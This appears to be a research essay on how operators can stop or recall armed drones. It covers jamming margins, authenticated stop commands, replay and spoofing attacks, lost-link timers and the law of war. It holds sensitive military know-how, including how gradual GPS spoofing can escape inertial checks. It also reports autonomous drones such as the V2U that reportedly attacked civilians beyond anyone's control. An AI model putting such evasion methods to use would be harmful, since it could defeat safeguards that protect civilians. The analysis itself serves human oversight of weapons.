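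The operator can also send the command more slowly. At 500 bits per second, each bit gets 20,000 pulses and the gain rises to 43 decibels, which is enough to overcome the jammer at 1 km. The command then takes half a second to send, during which the drone flies 15 metres.

An operator who loses a drone's video may still be able to stop it if the designers gave it a separate, slow channel for commands. Such a channel costs less than most of the alternatives.

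Repeating a command at normal speed is less useful. It works against intermittent jamming, because one copy may arrive in a gap. Continuous jamming affects every copy equally, so if the first is unreadable, the rest will be too.

A receiver can add identical copies of the command together before trying to read them, which has much the same effect as sending one copy slowly. When the jammer is 1 km away, the command falls 12 decibels short of being readable, and sixteen copies could at best make up that shortfall. The enemy can cancel the improvement by moving the jammer to 250 metres from the receiver, and a drone flying towards the jammer closes the distance even if the jammer stays put.

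### Frequency hopping

A radio that hops between frequencies in a secret order forces the jammer to guess the next frequency or cover the whole band. *LEMMO* (2026), a paper on using AI to interpret radio signals, describes one drone's transmissions. Its control link sent ten bursts within a 50-millisecond recording. Each burst lasted about 0.6 milliseconds and was about 2.6 MHz wide, and the bursts were spread across a band roughly 50 MHz wide. The video signal was about 20 MHz wide and did not hop.

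About 20 of those control bursts would fit side by side in the band. A jammer that covered the whole band would put only about a twentieth of its power on the burst, roughly 13 decibels less than a jammer that knew the right frequency.

How well frequency hopping works depends on the type of jammer. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a paper on drone communications, models a link with eight channels. A jammer that sweeps blindly through the channels hits one burst in eight, and one that stays on a quarter of the channels hits one in four. If the operator sends three copies of a stop command on randomly chosen channels, and every burst the jammer hits fails, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 percent with the sweeping jammer and 1.6 percent with the fixed one. A barrage jammer covers the whole band and hits every burst, so extra copies do not help unless the jammer is too weak to drown them out.

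A faster kind of jammer detects each burst and then transmits on the same frequency, which *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) calls reactive jamming. Against the control link in *LEMMO*, such a jammer would have less than 0.6 milliseconds to react before the burst ended, and shorter bursts would leave it even less time.

Frequency hopping adds little weight or cost, but in 2025 Jajcay still found it rare on FPV drones. Molloy, whose evidence runs to mid-2026, describes a gradual move to digital video links that switch frequencies this way. FPV operators have also expanded from mainly two bands in 2023, around 868 and 915 MHz, to a range of roughly 300–1,200 MHz between 2024 and 2025. Jammers along the front still leave gaps in that range. A drone with a second receiver on an unusual frequency could receive stop commands through such a gap, at least until the enemy noticed.

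Buyers will struggle to compare these claims. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) identifies the lack of standard benchmarks for anti-jamming performance in small drones as a significant challenge. A manufacturer can truthfully call a link "jam-resistant" after testing it against a weak, distant jammer.

### Antennas that ignore the jammer

A receiver with several antennas can combine their signals so that those from one direction cancel out. Wang, Fang and colleagues (*Jamming-Resistant UAV Communications*, 2025) built a two-antenna version that recovered the message even when the jamming was 40 decibels, or 10,000 times, stronger than the signal. If the jammer and the command transmitter had equal power, this receiver would let the truck-hunting drone receive commands from 40 km away with a jammer only 400 metres from it, even without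 spread spectrum.

The result comes from an experimental hardware platform, where the jammer may have been less troublesome than an enemy's would be. Two antennas can generally cancel only one jammer, so defeating three jammers in different places would take at least four antennas. The method also works poorly when the jammer and the operator are in almost the same direction. A small single-use drone has little room or budget for this equipment, but a larger drone or a relay might be able to carry it.

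### Satellites and relay drones

A satellite link lets the drone's antenna point upwards, away from jammers on the ground. A satellite 500 km up is 125 times farther away than a jammer at 4 km, so if all else were equal, the jammer's signal would arrive 42 decibels stronger. The antenna has to make up much of that difference. Satellite links also work beyond the horizon, which is their main attraction for long-range drones.

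Satellite links require a terminal that the drone can carry and power, and they depend on a supplier that may switch the service off. Russia became less able to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges after losing Starlink in February 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* reported in October 2026 that Starlink disruptions threatened Ukraine's progress against Russia's jet-powered drones.

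Relay drones can retransmit a signal from closer to the receiver and send it over hills. Since late 2025, Russia has used mesh networks, in which drones pass messages to one another, for long-range communications. Molloy also describes Ukrainian drones that hover at altitude to extend radio links.

A relay has to receive the command before it can repeat it, and to receive an operator 40 km away, it must be at least 4 km from the jammer. A relay circling over the middle of the search box would always be within about 3.5 km of both the truck-hunting drone and any jammer in the box, so a jammer there would keep it from receiving the command.

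A relay 5 km back towards the base avoids this if the jammer is close to the drone. The relay would then be 35 km from the operator and at least 4 km from the jammer, so the command would reach it with a margin of about one decibel. A directional antenna aimed at the base would increase that margin.

The force also has to keep a relay in the air for the whole mission. If the relay has the same 60-minute endurance as the drone, it has to be replaced or start home early. The enemy can also shoot it down. One relay can serve all 20 drones in a larger attack, so losing it could leave the operator unable to stop any of them.

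### Fibre-optic cable

A drone that unreels a fibre-optic cable behind it has no radio link to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that these make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Russia is also using more of them, including the fixed-wing Molniya, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

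Cables are also getting longer. Molloy puts the typical range at 15 to 25 km in January 2026 and cites reports of 40 to 50 km since then. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reports that in November a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100 km in Russia.

Cable is probably the best link available for aborting an attack. It carries both video and commands, and it keeps working when the drone drops behind a building. It is much worse for a recall. Jajcay, who had no personal experience with these drones, writes that they can't really double back or circle because the cable may tangle. An operator could turn one away from a bus but might be unable to bring it home or have it wait outside the box.

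Cable would not suit the truck-hunting drone. In 60 minutes at 30 metres per second it flies 108 km, more than the longest of those reels, and it spends much of that time flying back and forth over the same ground.

The cable can also break or snag. Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* describes a fence-like device that Ukraine has built to catch and cut the cables of enemy drones. Quality also varies. In *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a drone commander told Ukrainska Pravda that there were few truly reliable models on the market and always a queue for them.

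In 2025 a drone with 10 km of fibre-optic cable cost about twice as much as a similar radio-controlled model, according to Jajcay. The difference may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* reports that data-centre construction has caused a fibre shortage, and that one Ukrainian defence firm has seen prices rise tenfold.

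One Ukrainian unit has added a backup radio to its cable-controlled drones so that they can still reach their targets if the cable fails, according to DroneXL (2026). The same radio could carry a stop command, which otherwise could not reach a drone whose cable had snapped.

### Counts from the war in Ukraine

The most useful count of drones lost to jamming comes from Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with one Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. He recorded what happened to the team's flights:

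| Outcome | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming, without warning | About 3% |
| Lost to interference from other drones | At least 3% |

The remaining fifth or so failed for other reasons, such as flat batteries, collisions with trees and warheads that did not explode. The count leaves out flights that the team declined because it expected them to fail, so these figures understate the radio problem. But commanders sometimes insisted on flying into areas where they were almost certain that jammers were operating.

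This was one team with cheap analogue drones, and the technology has changed since. More recent figures are less useful for estimating how often a link fails. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*, a Ukrainian regiment reports suppressing 646 FPV drones and 50 Molniyas with electronic warfare, about 37 a day. The regiment does not give the number that got through, so the failure rate can't be calculated.

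Another Ukrainian formation, the 7th Air Assault Corps, claims in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) to suppress "up to 95%" of enemy drones by electronic means. It does not explain how it calculated the figure, and "up to" could describe its best day. The corps published the figure on a day that honours the armed forces' electronic-warfare specialists, so the estimate is unlikely to be cautious.

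None of these counts measures how often a stop command fails. They mostly concern drones that a person has to fly, and jamming usually ends those drones' attacks. An autonomous drone that lost its link to jamming on the same flights might have continued its attack, with no one able to stop it. Jajcay's figures still suggest that a force relying on a simple radio link could lose it on about a third of its flights, often near the target.

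Some of that jamming comes from a force's own side. Watling (2025) warns in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that jamming degrades friendly systems, and that units may have to coordinate it down to the platoon. This is the easiest kind of jamming to fix, because the force can switch off its own jammers. The drone unit's orders should therefore include a way to contact the operators of nearby friendly jammers, who may not know that a drone needs stopping.

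### When the enemy sends the stop command

An enemy who could forge a stop command would not need to jam the drone or shoot it down. The officer quoted by Laichter and Moroziuk says his unit did something close to this for a time, by sending Russian drones a command to reconnect. The drones disconnected from their real operator, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground.

Jajcay's drones used unencrypted analogue signals, so an enemy with a suitable transmitter would not have needed to break any code. The usual defence for a drone that accepts a stop command is authentication, in which the drone checks that the command came from someone with the right secret key.

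In the simplest version, the operator and the drone share a secret key. The operator's radio computes a short tag from the command and the key, then sends the command and tag together. The drone does the same calculation and obeys only if its result matches the tag it received. Someone without the key can only guess the tag, and the chance of guessing a 128-bit tag correctly is practically zero. At 10,000 bits per second, sending the tag adds about 13 milliseconds.

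Encryption hides a command's contents, but an enemy can still alter some encrypted messages in transit without reading them, or record one and transmit it again later.

This second trick, a replay attack, works even when the command has a valid tag. The enemy records a genuine abort order on Monday and plays it back during Tuesday's attack. To prevent this, each command can carry a number, and the drone can reject a command unless its number is higher than that of the last command it accepted.

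Numbering commands does not stop the enemy from replaying one that jamming kept from reaching the drone. Suppose the operator sends an abort while the buses are in the box, but the drone never receives it. The enemy can record the abort and play it an hour later to protect a column of trucks, and the drone will accept it because it has not received that number before. An expiry time of a few seconds on each command prevents this. The drone should keep time with its own clock, because the enemy may spoof GPS time. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than a tenth of a second in an hour, which is accurate enough.

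An expiry time limits how long the operator can repeat one command, because a receiver can add up only identical copies and a new expiry time changes the message. A few seconds of repetition are still enough for the slow command described earlier.

A false "resume" order is more dangerous than a false stop. If an enemy replays an old abort, some trucks survive, but a replayed resume order could send the drone back towards the buses. Although stopping is the safer mistake, the stop command still needs strong authentication, which also makes it easier to persuade a force to keep the command. If the drone accepted weaker proof, false stops would soon make it useless for hunting trucks, and its crews would probably find a way to disable the function.

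### Keys in a captured drone

Drones crash and the enemy collects the wreckage. If the whole fleet shares one key or one destruct code, capturing a single drone could be enough to stop them all.

Giving each drone its own key removes that risk, but stopping 20 drones then takes 20 separate commands. Sending them takes about half a second at 10,000 bits per second, but ten seconds at the slower rate needed to overcome a nearby jammer.

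With a digital signature, the operator can send one command to the whole group. The operator signs it with a private key that never leaves the base, and each drone carries only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. An enemy who opens a drone learns nothing that helps to forge an order. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long.

Signatures designed to resist quantum computers are much longer. Those from the smallest version of ML-DSA, a US government standard, are 2,420 bytes long. Sending one takes about two seconds at 10,000 bits per second. At 500 bits per second it takes 39 seconds, and the drone flies more than a kilometre in that time.

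A one-time code is shorter, needing only 32 bytes. Before the mission, the operator's computer creates a random secret code and runs it through a one-way function, whose output does not reveal the input. The drones carry only the output. To stop them, the operator broadcasts the code, and each drone runs it through the same function and checks that the result matches. The code works only once, so it suits a final order to break off but not a pause that the operator may later cancel. An enemy who records the code and replays it to the same drones only helps deliver the operator's order to stop.

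None of this protects the secret spread-spectrum or frequency-hopping pattern. The drone must store that pattern to receive anything, so an enemy who extracts it can jam exactly the right frequencies. The force needs a different pattern for each mission, or preferably for each drone.

Drones can also store their keys in memory that goes blank when it loses power, or in a chip that erases itself if someone opens it. The memory is cheap, but crews must load keys before every flight. The chip costs more, and a well-equipped laboratory may still defeat it. Short-lived keys are a sensible precaution in either case, because they may have expired by the time the enemy reads them.

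### Knowing that the drone has stopped

An operator who sends a stop command and gets no reply cannot tell whether it worked. The drone may have missed the command, or it may have obeyed and its reply may have been lost.

If commands and replies each get through 80 percent of the time, independently, the operator will receive a reply to 64 percent of attempts. When no reply comes, there is still a 44 percent chance that the drone received the command. The operator has to keep sending anyway, so a stop command should be safe to repeat. A command that switched the weapon between armed and disarmed would be a bad design, because a second copy would undo the first.

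The drone should send two replies, one when it receives the command and another when it has carried it out, for example by turning away or disarming the warhead. The second reply is needed because a drone can receive the command but stay on course if a control surface is stuck. Each reply needs its own authentication. Otherwise, an enemy who wanted the attack to go wrong could send a false confirmation, and the operator would stop sending the command.

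The drone's replies may reach the operator even when jamming blocks the operator's commands. If the jammer is 1 km from the drone and both are about 40 km from the operator, jamming and replies sent at equal power reach the operator about equally strong, and the 30 decibels of gain make the replies easy to read. An operator could therefore be receiving normal position reports from a drone that has not received a command for ten minutes.

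A simple remedy is to have the operator's radio send a numbered test message every second or so, and to have each of the drone's reports include the number of the last one it received. The operator then learns that the link has failed before needing to send a stop command, while there is still time to move a relay or use a slower signal.

The enemy can detect every reply a drone sends. Watling calls electronic intelligence the most reliable passive way of tracking enemy positions and drones. A force may therefore want its drones to stay silent on the way to the target, which is a fair reason to limit routine reports. It is a weaker reason to forbid a reply to a stop command, because surprise no longer matters once a drone has broken off its attack, although the force may still want to get the drone home.

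Until the second reply arrives, the operator should assume that the attack is continuing, and so should warn anyone who can clear the area and ask for an aircraft or air-defence unit that can shoot the drone down.

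## What a system does when no command can reach it

When jamming or terrain blocks all commands, a drone follows instructions loaded before launch. The instructions may send it home, keep it circling or let it finish its attack. The owner has no other control over it until the link returns.

The first edition (2009) of NATO's *STANAG 4671*, an airworthiness standard for military drones, requires each drone to have an approved strategy for what it does if it loses its control link. The flight manual must describe this strategy. The drone must try to regain the link by itself, through its own control station or any other available one. An alarm must alert the crew, and the station should show where the drone has probably gone.

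The standard is less useful for weapons. It was written mainly for fixed-wing drones of 150 to 20,000 kg that regularly share airspace with other aircraft, so a 50-kilogram Mini Harpy is too light. It also does not cover deliberate interference with the link, the release of weapons, or flight that the crew cannot predict. A drone that searches for its own targets under jamming involves all three. NATO issued a newer edition, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), but Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, still lists similar gaps.

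### Six responses to a lost link

Planners can combine several responses, for example by having a drone circle for two minutes and then fly home.

| Response | Usual trigger | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The keep-alive timer runs out | The drone, and people near the target | Too little energy, a false position, or friendly air defences on the route |
| Loiter | A short loss of link | The chance to resume the mission | The drone circles inside the jamming until its energy runs out |
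| Land | Low energy, or no safe route home | People under an uncontrolled crash | Bad ground, or an enemy who finds the drone first |
| Continue | Loss of link after someone has authorised the attack | The mission | Nobody can tell the drone about a ceasefire or a bus |
| Disarm | Loss of link, a fault, or leaving the permitted area | People, from the warhead | The falling drone can still kill someone, or the mechanism can stick |
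| Self-destruct | A time limit, a boundary, or a missed target | Secret technology, and people who might find the warhead later | Debris, a false trigger, or a charge that does not explode |

The right response to losing contact can change during a flight. After about minute 38, the imaginary truck-hunting drone can no longer fly back to its base, so its instructions from then on should be to fly to a holding point or an emergency landing place.

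Where a drone loiters also affects whether commands can reach it again. In the previous section's example, a jammer blocked commands from the base whenever the drone was within 4 km of the jammer. A drone that circles where it lost the link could stay just inside that distance and remain cut off. If it flew back a few hundred metres, to the last place where the link worked, it could receive commands again within seconds.

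### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

The US Navy lost its link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, on 2 August 2010, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. The helicopter's software should have returned it to base, but it flew north-west instead (FlightGlobal, 2010). It covered about 23 miles (37 km) at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of Washington's restricted airspace, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. The operators regained control after switching to another ground station.

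The Navy blamed a "software anomaly", restricted how that type of aircraft could fly and developed a fix. An operator's action also contributed, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010).

Accounts differ on what the helicopter should have done. A Navy spokesman said it should have returned immediately and landed, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. But Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) reports that it was programmed to circle. The difference may be a reporter's mistake. A crew that was wrong about the programming would look for its drone in the wrong place and warn the wrong people.

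The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by then. Those hours are weak evidence that the lost-link software works, because it takes over only when the link fails. Testers have to cut the link on purpose, at many points in a flight, to find faults in that software.

Emergency functions can also start by accident. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot cites a Pentagon test report in which a Fire Scout operator's headset wire pressed the space bar and set off the self-destruct mechanism. The blog calls the coverage sensationalist and suggests that pressing one key would not have been enough. NATO's standard requires safeguards against accidental triggering, and it does not accept blowing up the whole aircraft in flight as a way to meet its emergency requirement.

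### Setting the keep-alive timer

A keep-alive timer restarts with each message from the operator's radio, perhaps once a second. Its length limits how far the drone can fly without supervision. At 30 metres per second, the drone can fly 1.8 km on a one-minute timer and 18 km on a ten-minute timer, and the longer distance is more than three times the width of the search box.

A short timer also reacts to outages that would soon have ended by themselves. Suppose outages last three minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which an outage is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted. Then:

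share of outages that trigger the timer = e^(−timer / average outage)

| Timer | Unsupervised flight | Outages that trigger it | Missions that survive three outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.3 km | 95% | Almost none |
| 1 minute | 1.8 km | 72% | 2% |
| 3 minutes | 5.4 km | 37% | 25% |
| 5 minutes | 9 km | 19% | 53% |
| 10 minutes | 18 km | 4% | 90% |

The last column assumes that the drone abandons its mission as soon as the timer runs out. A force that wanted most missions to survive would set the timer to at least five minutes. But the drone hits a target 20 seconds after detecting it, so if the link failed at detection, even a one-minute timer would run out 40 seconds after impact.

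A better design would use separate timers for the weapon and the flight. After ten seconds without a message, the drone would break off any attack and hold fire until the link returned. After five or ten minutes, it would go home. A brief outage might then prevent an attack on one truck without ending the mission. If the link failed when the drone detected its target, the drone would break off 300 metres short. If the link failed during the last ten seconds of the dive, the drone would hit the target before the timer ran out.

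The weapon timer cannot be much shorter, because radios lose messages even without jamming. If the radio loses one message in five at random, a drone that is sent one message a second will miss five in a row about once an hour and ten in a row about once in 3,400 hours.

A keep-alive signal proves only that the transmitter is working, because a computer can send it while the operator is asleep or busy with another drone. The force could require the operator to press a key every minute or so, as some train drivers must, but this would add to the operator's work.

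### Limits on time and area

Limits on time and area still apply when the link is down, provided the drone can track the time and its position. Time is easier to track because the drone can use its own clock, and a time limit also caps the distance it can fly.

An area limit is only as accurate as the drone's estimate of its position, which usually comes from satellite signals. Suppose false signals make the truck-hunting drone calculate that it is 6 km west of its true position. It will search a box 6 km east of the one its commander chose. The boxes are 5 km wide, so they do not overlap, yet the drone's software will record every attack as inside the limits. If the spoofing continues, an automatic return will also take the drone to a point 6 km east of its base.

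A sudden jump of 6 km is easy to detect, so a careful enemy would shift the false position gradually. The drone can check for this with inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and do not depend on radio. But their errors build up:

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. An enemy who moved the false position no faster than this error grew could escape detection. Better sensors would make that harder, but they cost more.

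A drone can also navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. Russia has added this method to its Geran attack drones, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a similar method in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. The method is usually used to guide a weapon to its target, but it could also keep a drone inside its assigned area. It works poorly over water or in fog, and fresh snow can make the ground look different from the pictures.

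Planners have to decide what a system does when its sources of position data disagree. A drone near civilians should be set to hold fire, because it can no longer reliably tell whether it is inside its permitted area.

### Strike drones that crossed borders

In August 2025 a drone crashed in southern Estonia. Estonian officials thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone that Russian jamming had pushed off course on its way to a target in Russia.

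In March 2026, Ukrainian drones came down in all three Baltic states, and one hit a power plant's chimney. On 7 May, two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit an empty fuel depot about 40 km from the border, according to Höller's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but Latvia's defence minister resigned.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and accused Russia of "deliberately diverting" them. Höller calls this the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia uses the tactic. But Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia, because its own drones hit an ally. Electronic warfare is a plausible cause, but jamming can send a drone off course without anyone choosing where it lands.

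Latvia gave the same explanation for a drone shot down in June, according to CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot*, and for one that NATO fighters shot down near the town of Balvi in August (Карп’як, in *Винищувачі НАТО збили безпілотник над Латвією*). At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10–11 November during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

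None of these accounts describes how the drones were set to respond to a lost link or a false position. A rule that disarmed the warhead outside Russia might have protected the fuel depot, but it would have required reliable position data. It would also have given Russia a reason to spoof drones over its own territory so that they disarmed.

### The jammer's off switch

An enemy with a jammer can stop a drone that halts whenever it loses its link, but if the drone carries on instead, its owner may be unable to call it back.

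The best argument for having a system stop when it loses its link is that nobody can correct its mistakes while the link is down. The owner may also lose less by stopping than it seems. Jajcay's team lost about a third of its flights to jamming and interference, but the crew could have launched those drones again if they had flown home.

The strongest argument for letting a drone continue its mission after losing its link is that the enemy will put jammers beside whatever it most wants to protect. A drone that always stopped when jammed would be least useful against the most important targets, and soldiers who relied on it for protection could die. A live link may also add little safety when the target is a fixed military radar far from any civilians.

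Some forces have already chosen weapons that keep operating after they lose contact with their operators. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb with small drones whose operators selected the final groups of targets. The drones could adjust their flight paths if they lost the signal, according to Just Security.

Software on Russia's V2U drone selects its targets. Kohanets reports in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* that Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the drone in June 2025, when operators could still take control of it through a Ukrainian SIM card. Calibre Defence reports that the parts list also included a radio relay.

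By September, Ukrainian media were reporting that the V2U worked without any communications channel and had attacked groups of people, including at a market. These reports appear in the OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents.

Almost all the public evidence on the V2U comes from Ukraine. Wreckage is good evidence of a drone's parts but weaker evidence of how its crew set it up. An operator could have switched the link off, or a later version could lack one. The market attack also does not show whether the software mistook people for a military target or followed its instructions.

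If the reports are right, a Russian commander who learned of a mistake could do very little about a V2U in flight. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, the drone can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h, and Ukraine can shoot it down but not jam it. Unless the drone has built-in limits that Ukraine has not found, its flight is certain to end only when the battery runs out.

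A timer is a partial compromise, because a longer timer forces an enemy to jam the link for longer. A drone flying straight through the area covered by a jammer with a 4-kilometre radius loses its link for at most about four and a half minutes, which is long enough to set off a one-minute timer but not a five-minute one. To stop a drone with the five-minute timer, the enemy needs more jammers or a stronger one, which is easier to find and attack. The compromise works on the way to the target, but not if a jammer inside the search box blocks the link for the whole search.

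Another compromise is to let the drone finish only attacks that a person has already approved. Senator Schiff's bill, S. 4697, would require something like this, although its wording leaves room for approving a whole type of target. A stricter rule, under which a person must approve each specific target, makes most sense where limits set before launch cannot keep civilian vehicles such as buses out of the attack area.

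### Should a nuclear missile carry a destruct command?

Nuclear planners have argued since the Cold War about whether an owner should be able to stop a missile after launch, and the United States has chosen missiles that it cannot stop.

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Frankel (1990) made a detailed case for making it possible to destroy nuclear missiles after launch. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 that the owner of a weapon launched accidentally or without authorisation would make every effort to render it harmless. Frankel searched archives and conducted interviews but found no official American study of how to do this.

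Frankel proposed that satellites detect the launch and relay a secret code to the missile. He calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in high orbit would be powerful enough. Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest method, but the country under attack would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. He therefore wanted the missile to be destroyed in a way the other side could observe. A cruise missile could instead disarm its warhead and turn towards an uninhabited area.

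The main objection was the Strategic Air Command's old fear that an enemy might learn to trigger the device. Retired submarine commanders also told Frankel that it would add complexity and make missiles less reliable. Critics could also argue that a president able to cancel a launch might order one as a bluff.

Guessing the code was not a serious danger. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion combinations, so an enemy allowed 100 attempts would have a 1 in 43 million chance of finding it. Frankel suggested storing the codes in several places or splitting them into parts to deal with theft. He thought the nuclear history of the previous 40 years made the bluffing scenario unrealistic.

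His strongest reply was a "disable code". Once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, they could send it to switch off the missile's destruct receiver permanently, which would make a stolen destruct code useless.

This answers the objection for a deliberate war, but leaders could no longer recall a missile launched on a mistaken order. Frankel would have left the receiver on for launches made in response to a warning of attack, giving leaders about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was false. A stolen code would still work during those minutes.

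Others have revived the idea. In 2001 the former senator Sam Nunn proposed self-destruct devices as cheaper and more effective than missile defence against accidental or unauthorised launches (Cole, 2001, *Strategic Weapons*). In the 2024 essay that Amida published, the retired general John Allen and the company's chief executive, Peter Levin, argue that modern encryption makes a secure abort link possible and that the link should also cover mistaken orders.

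The Air Force relies on safeguards that work before launch. Its rules for nuclear software make it much easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one, according to the Arms Control Association. These safeguards reduce the need for a destruct command, but they cannot stop a missile once it is in the air.

The missile debate applies only partly to jammed drones. A jammer can block a destruct command but cannot imitate one, so a jammed missile stays on course. A keep-alive timer ends the mission when jamming cuts off the signal. Owners should therefore prefer a destruct command if they mainly fear losing weapons to jamming, and a timer if they mainly fear an attack that nobody can stop. Frankel's disable code suggests a useful setting for drones, which would let a commander switch off the timer for a particular mission but require that choice to be made openly before launch.

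### What the law requires of mines and torpedoes

Two treaties already require certain weapons to become harmless without an order from anyone. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers automatic contact mines at sea and torpedoes:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
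- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

The one-hour rule works much like a keep-alive timer, but a drone can travel much farther than a mine in an hour. A mine in a current of one metre per second drifts 3.6 km, while the truck-hunting drone could fly 108 km.

By its own terms, the convention applies only when every country in the war has joined it, and Russia never did. Many lawyers regard its main rules as customary law, which binds countries that have not joined. But the text covers torpedoes and mines that explode on contact, not aircraft. A lawyer could perhaps argue that an explosive underwater drone is a torpedo, but it would be much harder to argue this for a flying drone.

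Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers mines on land and limits how long some anti-personnel mines may stay active. The limits apply to mines that a force scatters from a distance, for example by artillery or aircraft, and to mines that troops lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

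If a force laid 5,000 of these mines, up to 500 could remain after 30 days and up to five could still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can therefore fail in only 1 percent of the mines that did not destroy themselves.

These are design standards, and weapons may do worse in the field. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, clearance teams found that Israeli M85 submunitions, bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism, had often failed at rates of 5 to 10 percent, although tests had suggested about 1 percent.

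The protocol's rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is looser. They need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no maximum failure rate or time limit for them. It does not cover anti-ship mines.

The protocol defines a mine as a munition that is placed under, on or near the ground or another surface and is set off by a person or vehicle being present, coming close or touching it. A drone in flight is therefore not a mine. A drone that landed beside a road and exploded by itself when a truck passed might well be one. It would probably fall under the looser rule for anti-vehicle mines if it counted as scattered from a distance. It would not be a mine if an operator watched through its camera and chose when to detonate it.

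States could still apply the protocol's failure limits for mines to drones. Suppose the Army launched 5,000 truck-hunting drones and 1,000 found no target. If 10 percent of those failed to destroy themselves, 100 live warheads would be left on the ground. With a backup as good as the one the protocol requires for anti-personnel mines, about one would still work after four months.

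## Who answers when a system is not stopped

The law of war requires attackers to stop some attacks after they have begun. This rule is in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions' protection of civilians. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

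The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual includes cancelling or suspending an attack on new information among those precautions. The American duty to cancel or suspend therefore depends on what is feasible, while the protocol's wording is absolute. This difference rarely matters in practice, because a court is unlikely to punish someone for failing to do the impossible. Under both versions, a soldier may not attack a vehicle they know is a civilian bus.

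When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty covers only people with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. Jamming can leave someone with the authority to stop an attack but no practical way to do it.

### When nobody can see or reach the weapon

Suppose the imaginary truck-hunting drone is flying towards a bus and its link is down. The operator has no practical way to stop it. Someone who can send a fighter might, and the duty under Article 57(2)(b) would fall on that person if they know about the bus. If nobody can reach the drone in time, the article no longer requires anyone to act.

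The article does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. An infantry platoon may see the buses while the operator does not, or the drone may transmit pictures of them that nobody is watching. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so an operator who ignored a working video feed would have a weak defence, but the protocol does not require every weapon to have a video feed.

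One common answer is that responsibility moves back to the decision to launch. Article 57(2)(a) supports this by requiring planners to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods, and by forbidding attacks they expect to cause excessive harm. The Pentagon's manual similarly treats the law's duties as binding people, not weapons, and suggests that precautions with an autonomous weapon may include monitoring it or building it to deactivate after a set time.

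On 12 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. A passenger train reached the bridge while the bomb was in flight, and the aircrew noticed it too late. They then launched a second bomb at the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died.

A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found no basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second, but still recommended against investigating it. The first bomb could be judged by what the crew knew at launch, but they had new information and a chance to act on it by the time of the second.

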